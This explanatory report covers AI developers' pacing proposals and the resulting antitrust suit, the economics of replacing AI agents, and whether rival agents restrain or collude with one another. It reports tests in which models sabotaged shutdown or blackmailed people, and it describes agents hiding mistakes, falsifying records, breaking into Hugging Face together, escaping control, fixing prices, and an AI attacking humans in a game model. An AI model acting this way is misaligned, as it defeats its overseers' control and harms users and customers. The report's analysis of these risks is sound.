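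He recognised that some agreements between developers might be illegal. He asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). He thought regulation would work better than a voluntary agreement because it would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted developers to start setting standards themselves.

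Sam Altman replied on X the same day, agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and saying that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. He welcomed the idea of federal safety rules, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to begin. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, also responded favourably.

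### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that competition keeps improving the services they pay for, so an agreement to improve more slowly gives them less for their money. Their main evidence of an agreement is what the four companies' leaders said on 12 September. They also cite the July letter on pacing, which senior staff at several developers had signed, as evidence that talks began earlier.

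According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs accept that a developer may slow down alone, and that developers may ask the government for regulation or even for an antitrust exemption. The law largely requires them to accept this. Since a 1961 case about railways, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. That protection covers much of Amodei's essay, but it wouldn't cover a private agreement made during the lobbying.

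The plaintiffs are suing under Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Companies can't violate Section 1 by acting alone or by merely behaving alike. If the Hugging Face breach frightened each developer into delaying its next model, subscribers would get slower progress but have no claim under this law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that courts should dismiss a Section 1 case unless the plaintiffs allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

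An agreement doesn't have to be written down, though. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two cinema chains wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to make other cinemas charge a minimum ticket price. The letter named all eight, so each knew the others had received it. Nobody proved the distributors had discussed it with one another, but they largely did what it asked, and the Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy.

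The subscribers could present Amodei's essay as a similar invitation and the replies as acceptances. The July letter may also support their case. It described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. If a developer would lose business by slowing down alone, it is harder to explain why several would slow down at once without an agreement.

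But the film distributors carried out a specific request, while the replies to Amodei included no limit on training and no date. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed the plan. Altman firmly committed only to admitting evaluators, which any developer can do on its own. Musk doubted that research would slow.

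The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some work in 2026, but OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents and warnings, and some began before the essay. The subscribers would need to show which models they would otherwise have had, and when.

SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and to invoke arbitration, a private hearing in place of court. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reports that the subscribers urged the judge on 27 October to refuse. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate SpaceXAI from the others. That ruling was about who belongs in the case and did not decide whether the companies had agreed on anything.

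### Would safety be a defence?

If the subscribers proved an agreement, the court would have to decide whether it was illegal. Courts treat price fixing, market sharing and plain agreements to restrict output as illegal *per se*, so the companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which requires the plaintiffs to show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can answer that it also benefits competition, but the plaintiffs can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

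An agreement to limit training could count as a restriction on output. Holland & Knight think its form would matter a great deal, and that a court would view developers more favorably if they jointly funded safety research but each set their own timetable than if they promised one another to slow down.

Under either test, arguing that the public is safer when they compete less may not help the developers. The National Society of Professional Engineers made this argument in a case the Supreme Court decided in 1978. Its code of ethics forbade engineers to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society said that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Court refused to consider whether this was true. It held that only Congress can make exceptions to the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition is good for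 customers, in safety as well as price. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court again refused to excuse a restraint because it served a social goal other than competition.

These rulings rest on the assumption that customers who can choose freely will choose well enough to keep products safe. That assumption is weakest when buyers can't judge safety or when the harm falls on someone else, and both are often true of AI. A judge who thought the assumption was false for AI would still have to apply it.

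Developers would do better to argue that their cooperation helps competition. For instance, a shared safety test could let buyers compare AI systems they can't judge themselves, which would help a careful developer win customers from a careless one. This argument is much harder to make for a limit on training, because the point of the limit is to make developers compete less.

### The shelter that exists

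The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects some joint research. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and if its members notify the government in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount. If an illegal slowdown cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, they would lose $600 million and the developers would normally owe $1.8 billion.

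Developers could use the Act to set up a joint safety research project. But the Act generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it wouldn't protect a promise to train smaller models. Holland & Knight describes the Act's protection as only partial.

In 2000 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, published guidelines for companies on working with competitors. They withdrew them in December 2024. In September 2026 the Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and antitrust experts were still asking for some in mid-November.

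Developers can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that a favourable answer may persuade a court but doesn't stop customers from suing. The government mediation that Amodei has requested would have the same weakness. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that officials had known of their price scheme and tacitly approved it. Developers would need an act of Congress for full protection.

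### What each kind of cooperation costs customers

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), by the lawyer Nicholas Felstead, lists the main ways developers could cooperate on safety, from testing one another's models to pausing development together. The table compares four kinds of cooperation. The legal risks are rough estimates based on Mondaq's analysis, which puts technical warnings well within the law and agreements on release dates or training much closer to the legal limits.

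| Cooperation | Cost to customers | Danger it could reduce | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared safety tests | Very little, and buyers may learn more | Faults that one developer would miss | Low |
| Incident reports | Very little | Accidents that repeat a rival's mistake | Low |
| Agreed release delays | They use older models | Misuse, and faults that more testing would reveal | High |
| Agreed training limits | Models fall further behind what they could have been | Accidents during development, as well as after release | Highest |

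Suppose AI assistants improve enough every month to be worth an extra $1 a month to a subscriber. If all developers hold back each new model for three months, subscribers always use a model that is three months out of date and lose $3 a month in value. If developers instead agree to halve the rate of improvement, subscribers lose $6 a month after one year and $12 after two.

Shared tests and incident reports are therefore the easiest to defend, but they do little to slow the race. Release delays would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the model involved was unreleased. Musk's suggestion of holding back new capabilities has the same limitation, since customers would wait while the riskiest research continued. Training limits address that research directly, but they also harm customers the most.

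The harm to customers can depend on the details of the agreement. A pause that starts only when a model fails a particular safety test doesn't harm customers if every model passes. An incident report, however, could reveal what a rival is training and when the model will be ready, which would help developers coordinate their releases. Limits on training also require inspection, or a developer could break them in secret. But inspection could also help developers enforce an agreement to keep prices high, so an inspector should report violations without sharing each developer's plans.

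### The argument over an exemption

Felstead wants Congress or the antitrust agencies to protect cooperation on safety. He argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can stop developers from cooperating, and that careful developers acting together would reduce risk more than each could alone. Anthropic had asked the government for guidance in 2024. Some cooperation has still gone ahead without new protection. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share safety information. Fear of the law may matter more for agreements that would slow development.

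Several current and former antitrust officials think the existing law is enough. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said genuine cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts in November and found that most opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One expert warned that officials who weighed safety against competition might be going against the ruling in the engineers' case.

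These officials and Felstead would all allow shared tests, but they disagree about a coordinated slowdown. Existing law may forbid one, but Kanter doesn't see that as a reason to change the law, because he doesn't think developers need to coordinate to make safe products. His argument is persuasive for faults that each developer can fix in its own models, but less so if competition keeps a developer from taking the time to fix them.

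Other critics suspect that the leading developers want protection from newcomers. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. This exemption would go much further than the narrow waiver for safety conversations in Amodei's essay.

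David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, has made a similar complaint about regulation, arguing that large developers can absorb its fixed costs but small ones can't. An audit that costs $20 million a year would be trivial for a company with $30 billion in revenue, but would take half the revenue of a company with $40 million. Congress could exempt small developers, and Amodei's proposals are mainly about frontier companies. But some safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, and an exemption would leave that danger in place.

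In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but questions whether the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that keeps everyone in their present position.

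Amodei also wants the government to set the pace. In a second essay on 30 November, he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes Amodei's proposals for Congress, which include independent audits, government power to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Customers could still use the new model during the wait, but its successor would probably arrive later. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which developers could raise only by proving their safeguards.

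A law of this kind would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with one another. It would also give people who never buy AI some say through their votes. But the government has to be willing to act. President Trump responded to the September essay by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", and by 2 December Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

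Neither an American law nor an agreement among the four companies would bind developers in China. In mid-2026, the best model from the Chinese developer Z.ai was about seven months behind OpenAI's. If American developers halved their rate of progress and Z.ai kept up its own, Z.ai would catch up in about 14 months. Customers would then lose less from the slowdown, because they could switch to Z.ai, but the slowdown would also do less to protect the public. Z.ai might slow down too, though, since followers learn from the leaders' work. Amodei wants to preserve the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, but those restrictions may make the Chinese government less willing to join the international agreement he also wants.

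## Can customers discipline an AI agent by replacing it?

Suppose a small company uses an AI agent to order its supplies, and the agent keeps paying too much. The company cancels it and signs up for another. A human buyer fired for this would lose a salary and might be more careful in the next job. The AI agent has no salary to lose, and the same software keeps buying for its other customers as before.

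When a customer replaces an agent, the businesses behind it lose revenue, but the one that caused the problem may not. *The Coasean Singularity* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes companies that build their own models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, from operators that adapt someone else's model for a particular job, such as Harvey and Sierra. Suppose a customer paid its operator $100 a month, and the operator passed on $20 of this to the model's developer. If the model is at fault and the customer moves to another operator that uses the same model, the old operator loses its $80 but the developer loses nothing.

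### An agent with nothing to lose

Lawyers call someone too poor to pay damages "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such people may take too little care, because they can't lose more money than they have, however much harm they cause.

Suppose a precaution costs 2 and halves a 1% chance of doing 1,000 worth of harm. It prevents 5 of harm on average, so it is worth taking. But someone who owns only 100 can lose only 100, so the precaution saves that person 0.5 on average. It pays only for someone who owns at least 400, and an agent with no assets saves nothing by taking it.

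The law could let agents own money. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers making agents legal persons, as corporations are, so that people could sue them and courts could seize their assets. This would help compensate victims, but it might not make the agent more careful. Shahidi and colleagues point out that agents get no benefit from money itself, although developers can program them to pursue it. Seizing the money would mainly deter whoever provided it.

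Hadfield and Koh also consider registering every agent to a person or company that is responsible for all its actions. But the law seldom holds people liable for things they could not foresee or prevent, and it usually holds a principal liable only for acts within the agent's authority. An instruction such as "go make $1 million" covers almost anything, and the person who gives it may have no reliable way to limit what the agent does.

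Some models act as if they had something to lose. Hadfield and Koh cite tests in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism and a Claude model tended to blackmail people it identified as trying to shut it down. Tests like these can't show how often agents would do this at work. But if an agent does act to avoid replacement, threatening to replace it may lead it to hide its mistakes, which can be easier than avoiding them.

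### The same agent under another name

A seller who owns little may still behave well to protect their reputation, but only if a bad one is hard to shed. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick studied online communities where anyone can start again under a new name. They found that members can still cooperate, but have to distrust newcomers until they prove themselves.

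Suppose an operator can gain 30 by letting its agent cheat a customer, and can then relaunch the agent under a new name for free. Cheating is then profitable every time. If customers pay any unknown agent 8 a month less for its first five months, a new name costs the operator 40 and cheating is no longer profitable, but every honest newcomer loses the 40 too. Friedman and Resnick suggested charging for names, or giving each person a single name that they can't replace.

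Hadfield and Koh note that AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration yet. Shahidi and colleagues write that when a platform bans someone for misusing agents, that person can open more accounts. One remedy is to check that each account belongs to a different human, and the World Foundation has built a system that does this by scanning irises.

Knowing who owns an agent doesn't tell a customer which model runs it, and a developer can update the model without changing the agent's name. After an update, three years of good work may be a poor guide to how the agent will behave. A useful record would therefore have to identify the model version as well as the owner.

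The record would also have to be hard to fake. Hadfield and Koh warn that agents might erase or falsify their own histories. They cite a model by the economist Harry Pei in which players can manipulate their records, and cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived but can sometimes survive if they last a moderate time. Software can last indefinitely, so limiting how long an agent may use one record might help sustain cooperation.

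### Work that nobody checks

People use agents to save time, but checking an agent's work uses up the time saved. To find out whether an agent booked the cheapest suitable flight, the customer would have to repeat the search. Much of an agent's work is therefore close to a credence good, which is one whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after they receive it. Some of the work is easy to check, though, such as whether a program runs.

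If one in 50 of an agent's purchases is bad and the customer checks one purchase in ten, the customer will find a bad one only once every 500 purchases on average. A customer who wants strong evidence before replacing the agent will wait even longer.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop to find out how AI agents choose products (*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, 2025). They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels while models from several developers shopped repeatedly. All the models favoured products in the top row but differed in which columns they preferred. They were also less likely to choose products labelled as sponsored and more likely to choose those the shop endorsed.

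According to *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026), the same experiments suggest that agents may concentrate their purchases on a few products and that a model update can shift market shares substantially. The principal sees a purchase that looks sensible, but not the better product that the agent passed over in the bottom row.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues had customers' agents deal with sellers' agents in a simulated market. The customers' agents tended to accept the first proposal they received, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

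Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to resist adverts and sales tricks that work on people. However, Reusens and colleagues cite tests that found language models more susceptible to nudges than humans. Newer models may do better, but a seller who finds a weakness in one model can exploit it with every customer whose agent runs on that model, whereas a trick that fools one human shopper may not fool the next.

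A principal could have another agent repeat some of the purchases, which uses computing power instead of the principal's time. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to use agents to test other agents this way. The test works best if the two agents run on different models, because two agents on the same model would probably favour the same row.

Some bad conduct doesn't show in an agent's work. In November 2026, users of Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, sued its maker, Perplexity. They allege that Comet kept collecting the addresses of websites they visited after they had turned the collection off, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*. If the allegations are true, a user could have been delighted with Comet's work and known of no reason to leave.

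### When only the agent knows the job

An agent also becomes harder to replace the longer it works. When a company first hands its purchasing to an agent, it may still have two experienced buyers who could take the work back. A few years later the buyers have left, and knowledge of which suppliers deliver late and which give discounts is in the agent's memory.

A company that loses the staff who could do an AI agent's work can end up paying more for the agent. Consider a simple bargaining model in which the company and the agent's operator split the gains from a deal equally. Suppose the agent does purchasing work worth 100 a month, and the operator has no other use for the capacity. While the company employs experienced buyers, it could get 60 a month without the agent, so it keeps 60 plus half of the remaining 40, or 80. Once the buyers have left, it could get only 20 without the agent,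 so it keeps 20 plus half of the remaining 80, or 60. The operator can then charge 40 a month instead of 20 for the same work.

Hadfield and Koh describe two further effects that could make an agent harder to replace. Agents produce data as they work, and whoever holds the data can use it to improve them, so an agent that has done the job for years may outperform any newcomer. Agents may also work better with others of the same type, in which case a company that wants to replace one may have to replace them all.

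The company can protect itself by keeping its records in its own files, where another agent can read them, and by having staff do some of the purchasing. Both precautions reduce the saving that made the agent attractive. A competitor that skips them will have lower costs until something goes wrong, so competition among principals may discourage them from keeping their agents replaceable.

### Agents that help people leave sellers

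An agent that weakens its principal's position against the agent's operator can still strengthen that position against everyone else. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents make searching and bargaining much easier. An agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and read every review. It can also start negotiating a summer rental 18 months early, because waiting takes it very little effort. They expect the largest benefits where sellers profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call.

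A few such agents could protect many other customers. In the critical-loss illustration, the firm could profitably cut quality because only 8% of its customers would leave, and the cut would be unprofitable only if about 9% left. If 2% of customers had an agent that always noticed the cut and switched, the firm would lose that 2% plus 8% of the rest, or about 9.8% in total, and the cut would no longer be profitable.

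This assumes that the agent can detect the drop in quality, which is much easier for delivery times than for toy safety. It also assumes that the firm can't recognise agents and maintain quality only for them.

Shahidi and colleagues acknowledge that the internet is a reason for caution. Many economists expected easy online comparison to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to, partly because sellers found new ways to make their offers hard to compare.

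In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants*, Huang and Xiao (2026) simulated how sellers might respond to AI assistants. Language models played renters, assistants and six car-rental companies. The companies charged about $70 a day for a car that cost them $80 to provide, and made up the difference with two fees. They charged up to $15 for returning the car short of fuel and up to $12 for an add-on that renters had to cancel online before a deadline. An assistant could cancel the add-on but could not refuel the car.

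The simulated renters read the terms on 82.5% of days but cancelled in time on only 36% of rentals. The cancellation rate rose to 97% when an assistant could cancel for them and to 93% when it could only advise them, so these renters mostly needed a plan and a reminder.

Huang and Xiao ran 30 car-rental markets in which half the renters had an assistant. Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day while the companies' terms stayed fixed, and $8.70 once the companies could respond by raising the daily rate and cutting the fees. About $3.70 of that $8.70 came from renters who would otherwise have failed to book a car and paid $120 for taxis, so it had nothing to do with fees.

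Huang and Xiao found no clear evidence that renters without assistants paid for everyone else's savings through higher daily rates. Those renters paid $0.38 a day more on average, with a margin of error of $0.94. But the simulated renters read far more than real people do, since in a study Huang and Xiao cite, at most 1% of online shoppers opened the licence terms. When the simulated renters didn't read, those without assistants paid about $5.60 a day more, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The results also depended on which model played the companies, since one model charged no fees most of the time. The simulation is better evidence of how sellers could respond than of how much real customers would save.

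The companies could also defend themselves simply by accepting cancellations only by phone. When they did, renters with an assistant cancelled in time on just 13% of rentals.

### Shops that turn agents away

Real sellers have gone further and tried to keep agents out altogether. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow this. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025.

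Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, and on a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken both, and barred its agents from Amazon's systems. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains.

On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers when the user sent the assistant there. In September the court left its ruling in place. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's view that a ban "would impair consumer choice".

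The ruling makes it easier for people to use their own agent at an online shop, but it may also make them more responsible for what the agent does. If the law treats the user as the one who enters a website, a website that suffers damage may have a weaker claim against the developer, which has far more control than the user over how the agent behaves.

The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to admit agents. On 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the sites Muse could shop on. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves relied on contract law instead of hacking law. *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December a judge rejected some of the amended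 claims but let Amazon continue with those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads.

Amazon objects that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised recommendations. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports Perplexity's claim that Amazon's real worry is that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its adverts. Amazon and Perplexity may both be right, since an agent that can log in to someone's account is a security risk, and a shop that earns money from adverts has good reason to keep out agents that ignore them.

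A shop that excludes outside agents can offer its own. Shahidi and colleagues call this a "bowling-shoe" agent, after the shoes that bowling alleys lend to players, and contrast it with one that users bring. The shop's agent is convenient and can use the shop's data, but it may steer customers towards whatever earns the shop most. Customers can replace an agent they brought and keep using the same shops. If a shop admits only its own agent, customers who distrust that agent have to shop there without one or leave the shop.

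Requiring agents to identify themselves would make it easier to keep records of their conduct and hold their owners responsible. But it would also let shops block agents or offer them worse terms. An identification rule would therefore protect customers better if it also limited a large platform's grounds for refusing an agent.

### Agents that don't need customers

Replacing an agent puts pressure on its operator because the operator needs the customer's money. That pressure would be weaker if the agent could cover its own running costs. Suppose an agent needs $500 of computing power a month. If customers' payments are its only income and its operator won't subsidise it, it stops running soon after the customers leave. If it has $6,000 in its own account, it can run for a year without customers.

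*The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents their own cryptocurrency wallets and identities independent of any human operator. The paper describes a vision of the future and provides no evidence that agents can support themselves. An agent that sold services through its wallet would still need customers in the long run, and under the proposal customers could check a public record of its past performance.

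Customers could not discipline an agent by replacing it if it made its money by trading on an anonymous exchange, where nobody chooses whom to trade with, or if it ran on stolen computing power. Competition might still determine which of these agents survived, but it would favour those best at getting resources, whether or not they were useful to people.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes (2023) in which an extreme version of this happens. Machines in the model can produce either goods for people or more machines. Some are mutants that tend to multiply too fast, and the market can't perfectly separate them from sound ones. The mutants take over until machines produce only machines and people have nothing left to consume.

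The model is a warning about what markets could select for, not a prediction. Even if an agent had no customers, people could still stop it through the company that hosts it, the exchange that holds its money, or the courts. But they would first have to find where it was running, and then shut down every copy.

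## Will rival AI agents check one another or work together?

If people can't find or stop a harmful AI agent, other AI agents might. A bank's agents have reason to catch an agent that steals from the bank, and a shopper's agent has reason to expose a seller's agent that lies. On this view, people are safest when many agents work for different owners, because an agent that tries to take too much will face opposition from the agents protecting those owners.

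James Madison made a similar argument about government in *Federalist* No. 51 (1788). He didn't count on officials being virtuous, so he wanted to divide power among rival branches and give each the means and the motive to resist the others. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. But Madison considered this rivalry an extra precaution, because the main control on officials was that they depended on the people. An AI agent might not depend on people in this way.

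### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what machines value and more about whether they obey the law. In *Prefer Law To Values*, Hanson (2009) reports that most of his students wanted future robots to be weak, stupid and lower in status than people. Experts at a workshop were willing to accept very capable robots but thought it vital that they have the right values.

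Hanson compares living among robots to moving abroad. Someone forced to emigrate would look for a country where they could earn a living, buy things cheaply and not fear robbery, and would hardly care how its residents answer surveys about values. Once robots are far more capable than people, people would be more like retirees moving abroad. They would have little to sell and would live on their savings, so they would mainly need the robots to respect their property.

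In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that robots would have reason to respect the law that protects people because they would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. Robots planning to rob one group would have to worry about which group would be next. People who were well integrated into society would also hear of the plan early and could retaliate or suggest a different victim. He sees no more reason for such robots to exterminate people than for people today to exterminate retirees.

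Retirees are a reassuring comparison partly because they have children and votes, and because most workers expect to retire one day, whereas no robot expects to become human. The fear of being the next victim is also weaker when a clear line separates victims from everyone else. In the nineteenth century, American law protected settlers' property while the government took land from Native Americans, and few settlers concluded that their own farms would be next.

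*Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a post on LessWrong, points out that law protects the weak only while a majority, weighted by power, stays committed to it. People are probably safe among robots if any group of agents would have reason to keep that commitment, but they may not be if it depends on human traits such as empathy or conformism. Today's agents, unlike Hanson's robots, also own no property that a court could take.

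### Trade as a reason for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory in *AI Rights for Human Safety* to ask when AI systems would rather trade with people than fight them. They consider systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners'. In their model, each side can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack includes anything that permanently removes people's control.

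| | AI attacks | AI holds off |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| **Humans hold off** | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. A treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to punish a side that broke it and won.

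Salib and Goldstein propose giving such AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing power, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. In their game, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking.

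This sum treats a deal far in the future as worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that allowing for impatience would in general just mean that more deals were needed, but for an AI that is impatient enough, no number of deals will do. If each deal is worth *δ* times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth

3 / (1 − *δ*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *δ* > 0.9994.

For trade to keep the peace with one deal a day, the AI would have to value a gain a year away at 80% or more of the same gain today. With one deal a week, the figure rises to about 97%. Trade therefore keeps the peace only if deals are frequent or the AI places a very high value on future gains, though the payoffs behind these figures are only illustrative.

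Trust matters too, because attacking is still the best response to a side that is about to attack. Let *V* be the value of trading indefinitely and *p* the chance that the other side will trade. Trading is the better choice when

*pV* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1,000 / (*V* − 4,000).

Each side has to be 99.9% sure of the other if *V* is 5,001, but only 17% sure if *V* is 10,000. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights by law would help, because it would signal that people intend to trade.

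Peace may still leave people with very little. In another of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gave them more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90%, it could expect 72% from a war and people only 8%. Both would still prefer a bargain, but people might get as little as 8% of the total.

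The game also stops working if people have nothing to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect, because even an AI that is better than people at everything may gain by paying them to maintain its computers while it does more valuable work. But the AI would have no reason to trade if it could do every job itself without giving up anything of value.

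Salib and Goldstein's argument relies entirely on trade, not on rivalry among AI systems. They treat all AI systems as a single player, which they think may be accurate for the first very capable ones, since copies with the same goals could act as one. They would deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely, because large numbers of coordinated copies could remove the incentive for peace.

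### What mutual restraint needs

Rival agents can protect people only if they have separate interests, so that each gains more by exposing a bad agent than by joining it. They also need similar strength, since a crowd of weak agents may be unable to stop a strong one. Their mistakes have to be independent, because an agent can't catch a trick that fools every agent. Finally, the winners need a reason to keep honouring people's claims, because if two agents fight over someone's savings, the owner may lose them whichever agent wins.

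Rival agents are plausibly about equally strong for now, because the leading developers' best models have been only months apart. But counting agents or the companies that run them can overstate the number of independent sides. The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted together and all came from one developer. If thousands of companies run agents on the same model, a fault in that model could turn many of them against the same target at once.

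### Sellers that learn not to compete

To test whether agents with different owners keep separate interests, researchers have mostly had them set prices. Two sellers can each gain by undercutting the other, so competition between their agents should protect customers from high prices. But sellers who compete repeatedly can also learn to keep prices high without agreeing to, which economists call tacit collusion.

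Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a week at a high price. One that undercuts the other earns 15 for a week, but the other then cuts its price too and both earn 5 from then on. The undercutter gains 5 once and loses 5 in every later week. If *δ* is the value of next week's money relative to this week's, keeping the price high pays when

*δ* ≥ (15 − 10) / (15 − 5) = 0.5.

If the other seller notices a price cut only one time in five, the threshold rises to 5 / (5 + 0.2 × 5), or 0.83. Sellers therefore find it easier to keep prices high when they are patient and can watch each other.

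Emilio Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that simple learning programs can discover this strategy by trial and error, without being told to cooperate or having any way to communicate. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price will be in each situation. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival cut its price too, and both gradually returned to high prices. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, which would be impractical for any shop.

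Language models don't need that practice. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had agents running on GPT-4 set prices against each other, and the agents quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went. In both of these experiments, though, the competing agents were nearly identical, and real sellers' agents may not be.

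In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2025, revised January 2026), Keppo, Li and colleagues tested what happens when the agents differ. Most of the agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. They sold similar products that each cost $1 to supply. Each agent saw its own recent prices, sales and profits, and usually its rivals' prices. The researchers ran each set-up ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds each time. They made agents patient or short-sighted by telling them how much to value future profit.

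The table gives the main results. The competitive price is what sellers would charge if each maximised its immediate profit given the others' prices.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | $1.47 | 10% |
| Only one sees its rival's prices | $1.58 | $1.47 | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model | $1.78 | $1.47 | 21% |
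| A language model and a Q-learning program | $1.58 | $1.47 | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
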